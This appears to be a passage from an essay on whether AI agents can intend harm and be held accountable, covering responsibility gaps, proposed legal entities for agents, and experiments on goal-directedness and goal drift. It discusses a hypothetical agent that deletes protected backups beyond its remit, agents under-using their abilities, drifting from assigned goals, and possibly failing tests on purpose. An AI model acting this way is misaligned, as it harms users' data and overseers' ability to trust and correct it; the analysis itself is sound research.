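All these calculations need information that investigators seldom have. The table assumes the agent knew its command would destroy the only copies. If its model of the world contained just "a volume that nobody has read for 90 days", it could not have intended to destroy the team's data. Cano Córdoba's method leaves beliefs out, and he gives the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80. The car would appear to be speeding intentionally even though it was trying to obey the limit. He replies that the danger to other road users is the same, which is a good reason to repair the car but a weaker reason to say it meant to speed.

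Experiments can recover some beliefs, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing a language model's context easily changes its beliefs, and that models readily treat a described situation as an instruction to role-play. Goals are also hard to infer. Bellot and colleagues show that if a system pursues a proxy for its measured goal, an observer who assumes nothing about how the two are related cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any choice in new conditions.

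The designers' documents and messages may make it easier to learn what they believed. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies a similar test to design, and counts an outcome as intentional if an algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. The harness designers presumably had old logs summarised so that long jobs would fit in the model's context. Losing the handbook rule would then be a side effect of their choice, though perhaps one they should have foreseen.

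The intention attributed to an agent can also depend on which alternatives its act is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who can save two people and ruin his new shoes, save one person and keep them clean, or do nothing. He saves one. Compared with doing nothing, he intended only to save a life, but if the comparison includes saving two, he also intended to protect his shoes. Suppose the cloud-bill agent could have archived the backups for the same saving, with extra work that it counted as −3. Archiving would be worth 7, slightly less than deleting. If deleting is compared only with archiving, the agent intended to avoid the extra work. This comparison seems the most relevant to blame, because it concerns the safer option that the agent passed over.

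An investigator also has to rule out mistakes. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* describes a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like deceit, but the denial isn't meant to protect the profit. The paper suggests checking whether a model prefers a false answer mainly when the falsehood benefits it. In tests on two families of open-weight models, some apparently deceptive behaviour arose without the proposed mechanism, but in other cases the model's preference for a false answer did depend on what the recipient knew.

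A similar check could work for storage. Suppose an investigator gives the cloud-bill agent 50 protected volumes that cost money and 50 that are free. If it deletes 20 of the first group and 19 of the second, it is probably just bad at recognising protected volumes. If it deletes 20 of the first group and only one of the second, the saving evidently influences what it deletes. Asking the agent why it deleted them would be weaker evidence, because the question changes the context from which the model produces its answer.

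In long jobs, what an agent does after an act can also be evidence of what it intended. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), following Bratman, lists tracking whether one's attempts succeed among the roles of intention. Cano Córdoba similarly treats an agent as committed to an outcome if its quotient stays high while the outcome is possible but not yet certain. After running the deletion command, an agent that wanted a lower bill would have reason to check the bill, while one that wanted the data gone would have reason to look for other copies.

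## Philosophical arguments on autonomy, goals and accountability

Proving that the cloud-bill agent meant to destroy the research team's data would not settle who should answer for the loss. There are four main arguments against blaming the agent instead of the people around it on the grounds that it worked alone and pursued a goal. Most of these arguments prove somewhat less than they first seem to.

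### Animals, children and chess engines

Autonomy and goal-directedness together are not sufficient for accountability. A dog that steals a roast from the kitchen acts on its own and has a goal, but nobody thinks it owes its owner an explanation. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, uses dogs to distinguish agency from moral agency. People and dogs both perform acts, while a tree that grows leaves does not, but only people have duties that others can hold them to. Like the dog, a two-year-old who pushes a vase off a table acts but has no such duties.

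The chess engine is a weaker example. It picks its own moves and pursues a win, but List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that one can explain it equally well as a device with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. Someone who thinks agency matters for accountability could object that the engine has too little of it to be a fair test. This objection doesn't work for great apes, which List thinks plausibly have free will, but he doubts that they can bear moral responsibility.

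The argument leaves open whether autonomy and goals are necessary for accountability, or count towards it in combination with something else.

### Negligence and omissions

A nurse who forgets to give a patient a drug has to answer for it, even though the nurse pursued no harmful goal and, in a sense, did nothing. Organisations also answer for omissions, or should. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. Nobody at the ferry company had intended the sinking, but an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company.

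So a party can be accountable for a harm it neither chose nor wanted, but it doesn't follow that something with no goals can be accountable. We call the nurse negligent because the nurse could have given the drug and knew the patient needed it. A nurse who had fainted would not be negligent. List also regards a ferry company as an agent with its own goals, so the company is not an example of accountability without agency.

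The narrower conclusion is the useful one for AI. The engineer in the cloud-bill case never chose to delete the backups, but can still be held accountable for granting administrator access and then turning to other work, even if the agent is shown to have made that choice.

### Autonomy as a setting

Designers decide how autonomous a product is. A seller can move an agent several levels up Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale just by removing a step at which a human approves its actions. If accountability shifted to the agent as its autonomy increased, sellers would have a reason to remove that step.

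Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss if a person must approve its deletions, and a 3% chance if nobody does. Approval costs the seller $6,000 a year. A seller who has to pay for losses will keep the approval step, because $5,000 in expected losses plus $6,000 is less than $15,000. But if a rule treats any harm done without human approval as the agent's own, and the seller owes nothing for it, removing the step saves the seller an expected $11,000 a year and triples the chance of a loss, which other people would bear.

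List warns against letting people escape the consequences of risky decisions on the grounds that "the algorithm did it". *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) adds that, other things being equal, everyone who makes or uses AI agents would prefer their agents' actions to be hard to trace back to them.

Making accountability depend on a product's autonomy is a problem because the seller sets that autonomy. A seller could escape accountability by making its product more autonomous. It could also do so by making the product less autonomous. If approving an action made the approver accountable, the seller could have customers click "approve" thousands of times a day, far too often to read anything. The problem isn't that autonomy comes in degrees, since people manage to draw lines for children, who also become responsible by degrees but can't set their own age. The argument therefore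 rules out letting someone escape accountability by adjusting a product's autonomy, but it doesn't rule out demanding more care from people who grant an agent more autonomy.

### Goals that came from someone else

Himma gives the example of someone who injects another person with a drug that causes uncontrollable anger. Someone else directly caused the victim's behaviour, so the victim did not choose it freely. One might say the same of an AI agent, whose goals come from its training and instructions. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* makes the related claim that an agent controlled by a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. This fits the earlier finding that the creation process, rather than the finished system, often adapts to the effects of actions.

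But all goals come from somewhere. List observes that parents greatly influence who their children become, yet don't normally answer for what those children do as adults. It is also hard to say whose goals a language model agent pursues, if not its own. Arbel and colleagues trace its goals to the training data, two kinds of reward-based training, the developer's instructions, the user's request and the environment, and argue that the result matches nobody's own goals.

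A developer still differs from a parent in two ways. A developer can retrain a model or change its instructions after releasing it, while a parent cannot do the same to an adult child. A developer also supplies the same dispositions to thousands of customers, so a flaw that would look like bad luck in one case shows up as a pattern in the complaints. Both differences concern who can change the behaviour now, which seems a better guide to accountability than who first supplied the goals.

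### Control, norms and answers

According to List, an entity must meet three conditions to be fit to be held responsible. It must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgements. It must have the information it needs to make them, or reasonable access to it. It must also control which option it takes. A dog, unlike an accountable adult, does not meet all three conditions.

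The best-known account of control comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their account, the process that produced an act must respond to reasons. A person acting through that process must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral ones, and must, in at least some cases, act otherwise if given a good reason to. A person with a severe compulsion may fail the second requirement, seeing every reason to stop but acting on none of them. The process must also be the person's own, which Fischer and Ravizza think requires taking responsibility for it and seeing oneself as a fair target of other people's reactions.

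An investigator could test whether the cloud-bill agent responds to reasons. Suppose the agent gets 20 good reasons to leave a volume alone, such as a legal dispute over its contents, and 20 irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the server rack. If it leaves the volume alone for 17 of the good reasons and one of the irrelevant facts, its behaviour responds to reasons. If it does so for 17 of the good reasons and 15 of the irrelevant facts, it probably leaves the volume alone whenever anyone mentions it. The investigator would need to measure recognising a reason and acting on it separately, because Singh and colleagues found that models often detected a changed condition without revising their strategy. The test would not show whether the process behind the behaviour was the agent's own in Fischer and Ravizza's sense.

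Himma holds that a grasp of right and wrong requires being able to understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic moral principles, see which facts make a principle relevant, and apply principles correctly in clear cases. Language models can do much of this in writing. But Himma thinks that these abilities probably presuppose consciousness, and that it makes no sense to praise or punish something that cannot feel pride or shame. Véliz likewise argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms are not sentient, so they lack moral understanding and can be neither autonomous nor accountable.

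Whether consciousness matters this much seems to depend on what accountability is for. An unconscious system is the wrong target if the purpose is to direct resentment at someone who can feel it. It is less clear why feelings are necessary if accountability is meant to get an explanation, repair the damage and prevent a repeat. Dennett's conditions of personhood fall between these two views, since they require self-consciousness mainly so that people can give and listen to reasons. List borrows Philip Pettit's term "conversable" for an entity that others can challenge with reasons and that can justify itself in reply.

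Accountability also requires that the party that acted still exist and that others be able to identify it. The table compares four cases.

| Condition | Dog | Chess engine | Cloud-bill agent | Well-organised firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without step-by-step direction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pursues goals | Yes | In a thin sense | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to moral reasons | No | No | Open to testing | Yes, through its procedures |
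| Can justify what it did | No | No | Produces explanations, perhaps only by rereading its log | Yes |
| Changes its behaviour because of sanctions | Yes, with training | No | Only if they affect its goal and it knows this | Yes |
| Remains identifiable over time | Yes | Hard to say, given identical copies | Hard to say | Yes, through registration |

The first two rows hardly distinguish the firm from the dog. The differences that matter for accountability are further down.

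### The responsibility gap

If an AI agent doesn't meet these conditions, we would naturally look for a person who does. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that for machines that learn, there may be no such person.

Traditionally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Matthias explains this division in terms of control. The manufacturer describes in the manual what the machine will do, and this transfers control of the machine to the operator. For example, a candle's owner is responsible if it burns down a house in the ordinary way, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

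Matthias then imagines two versions of a vehicle on Mars. In the first, a technician steers it from Earth through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. In the second, the vehicle steers itself. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this to estimate how difficult new ground will be. It also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and the code correct, and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias adds that a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so an error is not necessarily a defect for which the manufacturer should answer.

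He concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be justly responsible for what they do, and that society must either give them up, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. In a passage that List quotes, Sparrow says that nobody can punish the machine, and that blaming the officer who ordered its use would sometimes mean blaming them for actions they could not control. He thought this made it unfair to use such weapons.

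List adapts a more exact definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap exists when something that can act, but that nobody treats as responsible, does something for which nobody else is fully responsible, although a normal human who did the same thing would be. The cloud-bill case probably doesn't qualify, because the engineer was careless. It would be a real gap if the engineer had restricted the agent's access, tested the agent on a copy of the system and checked its plans, and it had still destroyed the data through some unusual series of permitted commands. Many supposed gaps may be ordinary carelessness with a complicated tool.

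Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish responsibility gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A good log might help people explain a harm to those affected without making anyone culpable for it.

### Whether the gap is real, and whether it matters

Some philosophers deny there is a responsibility gap. Himmelreich argues that commanders have control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm, and that being in command can be enough to make them responsible. List thinks unpredictability alone does not excuse a manufacturer or operator. That seems right, since someone who lets a tiger loose in a park is responsible if it bites someone, even though they couldn't predict whom it would bite.

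Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, gives the example of a care home where robots help residents stand up and adapt to each person's preferences. One day a resident expresses his preference in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and together these cause the robot to pull too hard and too fast, injuring his shoulders and wrists. Porter accepts that in some cases like this, people lack the usual control and knowledge when the harm happens. But she argues that responsibility traces back to the decision to delegate the task, which involves both the people who use the robot and those who designed and approved it.

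Porter separates attributing a harm to people from blaming them for it. People who delegate are blameworthy if they were negligent or if their purpose did not morally justify the risk they imposed on others. This standard is strict, but a careful manager whose purpose justified the risk would meet it. The injury would then be attributable to people none of whom deserved blame. Much of the dispute seems to be about whether every serious harm caused by an agent requires a culprit. Those who think it does will say that a responsibility gap remains, while others will call the injury an accident.

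List accepts that responsibility gaps are possible and proposes ways to fill them. Regulators would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative, was fit to be held responsible, with assets or insurance to pay for harm. Where that isn't realistic, owners or operators could be liable even if they weren't at fault. He also mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would record a system's internal state as a flight recorder does. These measures deal with compensation and explanation much better than with blame.

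Another option is to accept some responsibility gaps. Peter Königs argues that people who worry about these gaps need to say more clearly when they occur and why they are bad, and he thinks the main worries are weaker than they appear. John Danaher argues that some gaps may even be welcome. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, whoever chooses between them will bear a heavy moral burden either way, which a machine could spare them. This argument has some force for tragic choices but very little for a cloud bill, where nobody had to delegate and the main attraction was the price.

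The definition offers some support for tolerating responsibility gaps. Himmelreich acknowledges that it also counts harm done by an animal as a gap, and people have long lived with such gaps. AI is different because someone decides to release it, usually for profit, and can decide how many copies to run.

### Accountable without being responsible

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) give autonomy much more weight. They argue that an artificial agent can be a moral agent, and accountable as a source of good or harm, even if it has no free will or mental states and is not responsible.

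Their criteria for agency apply at a level of abstraction, meaning a chosen set of features used to describe a system. An agent must be interactive (its state changes in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). They define morality as a threshold on the chosen features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. For the cloud-bill agent, the feature could be the number of protected files deleted and the threshold zero. The agent crossed that threshold on day nine, which is enough to count it as a source of wrong, regardless of intent.

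This approach lets a firm suspend or correct a harmful agent at once, without waiting for philosophers to agree about its mind. The criteria also affect what the firm should do. Replacing a worn brake pad is enough to fix the harm it causes, but reversing one bad action by an autonomous, adaptable system is not, because the rule that produced the action may produce others that nobody has thought to forbid.

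The verdict depends heavily on the chosen features, though. If the only feature is dollars saved, the cloud-bill agent did nothing wrong. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* makes a similar point by noting that a user sees an agent making decisions, while a designer can see the table that controls it. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* also criticises how Floridi and Sanders use interactivity, autonomy and adaptability.

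A larger limitation is that Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" in a weaker sense than usual. Calling an agent accountable identifies it as the source of a harm, but doesn't require it to explain itself or make up for anything. Someone could accept their whole account and still hold the engineer and the seller fully responsible.

### Firms, free will and moral agency

List gives autonomous systems a stronger role by comparing them with firms. Economists explain what firms do by attributing goals and beliefs to them, and List argues that if we can't explain something without attributing a property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking the property is real. On this view, a firm is an agent distinct from its members, who are responsible for its actions only if they knowingly and willingly carried them out, authorised them, or designed the organisation. Their combined responsibility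 may be less than the harm seems to call for, as with the ferry, where holding the company itself responsible could have made up the difference.

List thinks the same could be true of AI systems, and suggests that firms are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. But he thinks a system must meet the conditions for responsibility, and that filling a responsibility gap isn't enough. A hurricane isn't responsible for the enormous damage it may do, even if no human is responsible either. Well-organised firms can meet the conditions because they have compliance departments and ethics committees that judge what the firm may do. In 2021 List thought existing AI systems were far from being moral agents, but he saw no barrier in principle to AI systems becoming moral agents.

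One objection is that a firm can respond to moral reasons only because it has people in it who do, whereas an AI system has no such members. List replies that different mechanisms can produce the same capacity, and that what matters is whether the whole system has it. This is reasonable up to a point, but it means that the success of corporate responsibility is not much evidence that holding AI systems responsible will work.

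In his work on free will, List asks when an AI system could be said to choose. He requires three things:

- Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states like beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: those states make the difference to what it does.

The second condition seems to exclude any deterministic program. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Many different detailed states of the computer fit the description "the agent wants a 30% cut and knows that the backups cost $9,000 a month". Some of these states may lead the agent to delete the backups and others to message the engineer to ask, even if each state has only one possible successor. Both options are therefore open at the level at which people explain choices.

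Causal control means that the agent would not have acted as it did without the goal, and would have acted the same way with the goal in similar circumstances. Suppose the cloud-bill agent deletes the backups in 95 of 100 reruns. Suppose it does so in only three of 100 when its goal is instead to make the servers faster, and in 94 when it has the original goal but the servers have different names. Then the goal makes the difference. The exact pattern of numbers inside the model explains much less, because it changes with every server name.

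An AI agent could plausibly have free will in List's sense. List says free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires moral agency. He is among the philosophers most open to responsible machines, but he doesn't base the case for them on autonomy and goals alone. He disagrees with Himma and Véliz mainly about whether a system without consciousness could meet the remaining conditions.

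### Sanctions on anything that pursues goals

Arbel and colleagues give goal-directedness its most important role. They think the law will need to sanction AI agents themselves, because such agents make many decisions that no human reviews. They ask us to imagine a legal system that could punish only Walmart when one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. Walmart may have had no way to foresee the attack, while the employee could have prevented it by not carrying it out. An AI agent may likewise be the only party able to prevent a harm.

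Using sanctions to deter an agent, rather than to blame it, does not require the agent to feel anything. If a sanction would set back the agent's goal by more than the harmful act would advance it, a competent agent that knows this will refrain. The objection about dogs has less force here, since people do change dogs' behaviour with rewards and penalties.

To deter, a sanction has to reach the agent that acted. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead each is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so the law has to punish both. The number of agents, for the purpose of deterrence, depends on how their goals are connected.

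Counting AI agents this way is difficult. The article opens with a story set in 2030, in which a user accepts an offer to speed up a slow internet connection. An agent creates 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and no one can identify the agent that approved the connection. The original and its copies could count as one agent or as 18.

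Copying can include a model's weights, its instructions or its whole conversation so far, and it is unclear how much has to match for the copy to count as the same agent. Copies may not share a goal either. An agent whose goal is for users to get help can leave the work to a copy, but if its goal is to provide the help itself, the copy is a rival. A long-running agent may also have its model, instructions and memory replaced piece by piece, like the planks of the ship of Theseus. If the seller of the cloud-bill agent had installed a new model on day ten, an investigator on day twelve would have found a different model using the same notes and password.

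Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid these puzzles with a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An agent could act for it only with a secure digital key, or with a limited token issued by a keyholder, such as one that allowed purchases of up to $100. Any act with a valid credential would count as the A-corp's, and it could not defend itself by claiming that a subagent had exceeded its authority. Each act would also be traceable to an identifiable human owner.

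They expect A-corps to develop coherent goals without anyone having to look inside the models. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a keyholder has a strong reason to share control only with agents whose goals it trusts. An A-corp that chooses badly will waste its resources and eventually run out of computing power. Those that survive should behave like single agents and have resources they could lose in court.

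This deters harm better when an A-corp has more to lose. Suppose deleting some files is worth $9,000 to the A-corp, would cause a customer a $400,000 loss, and carries a 20% chance of a successful lawsuit. If the A-corp owns $20,000, its expected loss is $4,000, so it deletes the files. If it owns $100,000, its expected loss is $20,000, so it leaves them alone. If it deleted them anyway, the customer could recover at most a quarter of the loss from it. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for owners as a default, but note that courts can already reach an owner's personal assets in some cases, such as when the entity has too little capital.

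The timing of penalties also matters. An agent that cares only about finishing a two-week job loses nothing if a court seizes its assets a year later. Competition might eventually remove A-corps run by such agents, but only after they had caused losses to other people.

The proposal also relies less on autonomy and goals than its starting point suggests. Goals explain why a sanction might work, but liability would depend on the credential, the assets and the owner. If an A-corp deleted a customer's files, the customer could sue it without proving that the agents inside had a goal or establishing whether the model, the harness or the notes made the decision.

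## Experiments on goal pursuit in language model agents

A sanction can deter an AI agent only if the agent pursues some goal steadily enough for the sanction to set back its progress. Since 2025, researchers have tested how steadily language model agents pursue the goals people give them, mostly on small artificial tasks such as stacking blocks, crossing a grid or trading simulated shares.

### Not trying and not being able

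An agent that builds a poor tower may lack the skill, or may not have used the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by measuring a model's abilities first. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as:

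(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A weak model can therefore outscore a stronger one that uses less of its ability.

In one task, a model is given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically off by 0.8 cm and the average of 16 readings by 0.2 cm. To find out how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues first gave it a single block and asked only for the height. They then simulated a builder that made measurement errors as large as the model's and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

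With five blocks, a tower of two chosen at random reaches 15 cm on average, and a tower of the two tallest reaches 17.5 cm. Suppose that, given its measuring errors, a model could average 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models 30 times on each version of this and three other tasks. Most models did not fully use their abilities, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and context length did not explain the difference. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so.

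Other results also showed a difference between ability and goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which arrangement to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score measures something fairly stable. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did worse than its abilities allowed.

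This method deals with a common objection to behavioural measures, that they confuse lacking a goal with being unable to reach it. But it assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model also makes little effort when it has only one block to measure, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its score too high. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, stopping after one measurement could serve that goal instead.

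The same comparison could be useful after an accident. Suppose the cloud-bill agent finds the rule protecting the backups in 48 of 50 trials when that is its only task, but in 30 of 50 when it is also cutting costs. Lack of ability would not explain most of the failures, and a seller who had tested only the lookup would have overestimated how reliably the agent finds the rule while cutting costs.

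### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues tested whether an agent's behaviour follows its goal or incidental features of its surroundings. Their agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. It had to reach a goal square in a grid, one move at a time, and could see the whole grid throughout. The researchers generated 300 grids, ran the agent ten times on each, and compared its moves with the best ones available. It chose a best move 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Walls made a larger difference, lowering that share from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes.

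They then reflected or rotated each grid, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't make a grid harder, and none had a statistically significant effect on the agent's performance. An agent that had only learned to head for one corner would have done much worse on some of the altered grids.

Tests with keys gave a more mixed result. In one grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key. In another, the key was still there but the door was gone. A third had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed over a useless key. The researchers compared this third grid with an identical one without the key.

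| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% |
| Useless key, no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equal routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Two equal routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

The agent can evidently take a step that is useful only as a means. But it also picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves in that grid went towards the key. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, however, and some of these would have gone towards the key by chance. With two equal routes, an agent indifferent to the key would presumably pick it up in about half the runs, unless it had another reason to prefer one route.

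Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the goal in its prompt does not always override this association. Saying that the agent also wanted keys seems too strong, because it left the useless key alone in 83% of runs. An experimenter could test this further by giving the agent the key at the start and checking whether the detours stop. A similar association could lead the cloud-bill agent to delete anything with "old" in its name, even when this saved nothing.

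### Reading the agent's map

An agent that moves the wrong way may still be pursuing its goal but be mistaken about where things are. Arghal and colleagues looked for a representation of the grid in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. They trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to predict from these numbers what was in each square. If a probe succeeds on new grids, the activations contain information about the layout.

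On grids of 11 by 11 squares, the simplest kind of probe identified 39.1% of squares correctly and a more flexible one identified 75.7%. The flexible probe often labelled several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal, and it located walls poorly. However, its best guesses for the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two steps from their true positions.

The researchers then worked out the best moves according to each decoded map. The agent made one of these moves 82.5% of the time. An average of 57.9% of its moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, so many of its mistakes could have come from a faulty map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

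I would treat that figure with some caution.

Because the agent has only four possible moves, some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by chance. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map at every grid size, so the probe must have missed some of the information the agent used. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to one square for the agent and one for the goal. Allowing several candidate squares improved the match, but this would improve it somewhat even if the map were wrong.

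Another set of probes was used to predict the agent's next ten moves. The best one predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This is some evidence of a plan, though a fairly vague one. The map became harder to decode after the reasoning, perhaps because the model had moved from representing the layout to choosing its next move.

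A probe can show that information is present, but not that the agent uses it. To test whether the agent did, the researchers replaced some activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different position. This changed the agent's choices only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing those in a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, had no effect. It therefore remains unproven that the decoded map influences the agent's behaviour.

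Arghal and colleagues still think that behaviour alone cannot establish what an agent is pursuing. An agent might act on mistaken beliefs. It might also have a different goal and behave well, or deliberately fail a test, because doing so served that goal. Their experiment did not look for this kind of deception. In the cloud-bill case, a reliable probe could help show whether the model still represented the backups as protected when it deleted them. But an investigator would need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models usually do not share.

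### Persistence when things break

Crossing a grid takes a few dozen moves at most, while commercial agents may work for hours and run into problems that nobody anticipated. In *The Phantom Agent*, an article on AI and legal intent, Gervais and Nay tested how an agent responds to such problems. They asked it to build a web server that required users to log in, then introduced missing software, file permission errors, conflicts over network ports and corrupted settings. They ran 50 trials, varying the order and severity of the failures at random.

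The agent never switched to a different goal. It rarely just repeated a failed command and usually tried another method. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together, apparently because small fixes could not work and it had to start again with a new approach, such as a different programming language. When it gave up, it named the obstacles and did not substitute an easier task. In several of these trials, it had already written complete code that the sabotaged environment could not run.

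Zero cases in 50 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, so a firm that ran 1,000 similar jobs a month could see dozens of cases. A larger limitation is that nothing in the experiment, as Gervais and Nay describe it, gave the agent a reason to pursue another goal. The failures made the task harder, but no email contained a different request and no other reward was available. Claude Code also designed and ran the experiments and made the first assessment of the results, with little human steering.

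Persistence isn't always desirable, either. An agent that finds a way around a file permission error does well in this experiment, but in the cloud-bill case those permissions might be the only thing protecting the backups.

### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. They had each agent manage a simulated investment fund and told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then sent the agent news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, without directly telling it to change.

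The drift score compares an agent's behavior under pressure with its behavior without pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its available budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Four models from 2024 all drifted when the prompt merely stated the goal. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding to the prompt that this was the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift.

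Some of this drift might come from a reasonable reading of the instructions. A human fund manager told to maximise profits, who then received several emails from worried stakeholders, might conclude that the fund's owners also cared about pollution. Appeals to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm worked better on the agents than blunt demands, which fits this explanation. The stronger prompt ruled out that reading by telling agents to ignore emissions completely.

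In a harder version, agents were told to pursue profits temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profits. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, even when the profit phase lasted 64 rounds, and it only occasionally failed to sell old ones. Across the models, agents drifted more through inaction than through action, often investing new money correctly while keeping shares they should have sold.

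Arike and colleagues investigated why longer first phases led to more drift. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agents' own responses with random strings, agents became more likely to keep failing at the task as the number of examples grew. This suggests that agents tend to copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

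### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the share-trading test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. When given a strongly worded profit goal, all of them pursued it for 30 rounds with almost no drift.

The results changed when the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from the goal. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued to drift. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In the hardest version, which included a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably eliminated the drift within ten rounds. The others usually invested new money correctly but did not sell the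 unsuitable shares they had inherited.

An agent's own history can have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profits for 15 rounds, then, without announcing the change, rewrote its original instructions to call for low emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the reasoning version of Claude usually did too.

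The prompt's wording also affected the results. GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only when the prompt made clear that the budget included shares the fund already held. Without that sentence, models may have left old shares alone because they misunderstood the budget. A general tendency to put the original instructions above later messages did not explain the results. In a direct test of this tendency, Qwen3 did fairly well and Gemini usually followed the later message, yet Qwen3 was among the models that drifted most.

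The researchers also built a simulated emergency room where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models resisted the pressure and recovered from inherited drift better than in the trading test. Low drift does not imply good behaviour, because an agent with a perfect score in this setting would keep a critically ill patient waiting for lack of insurance.

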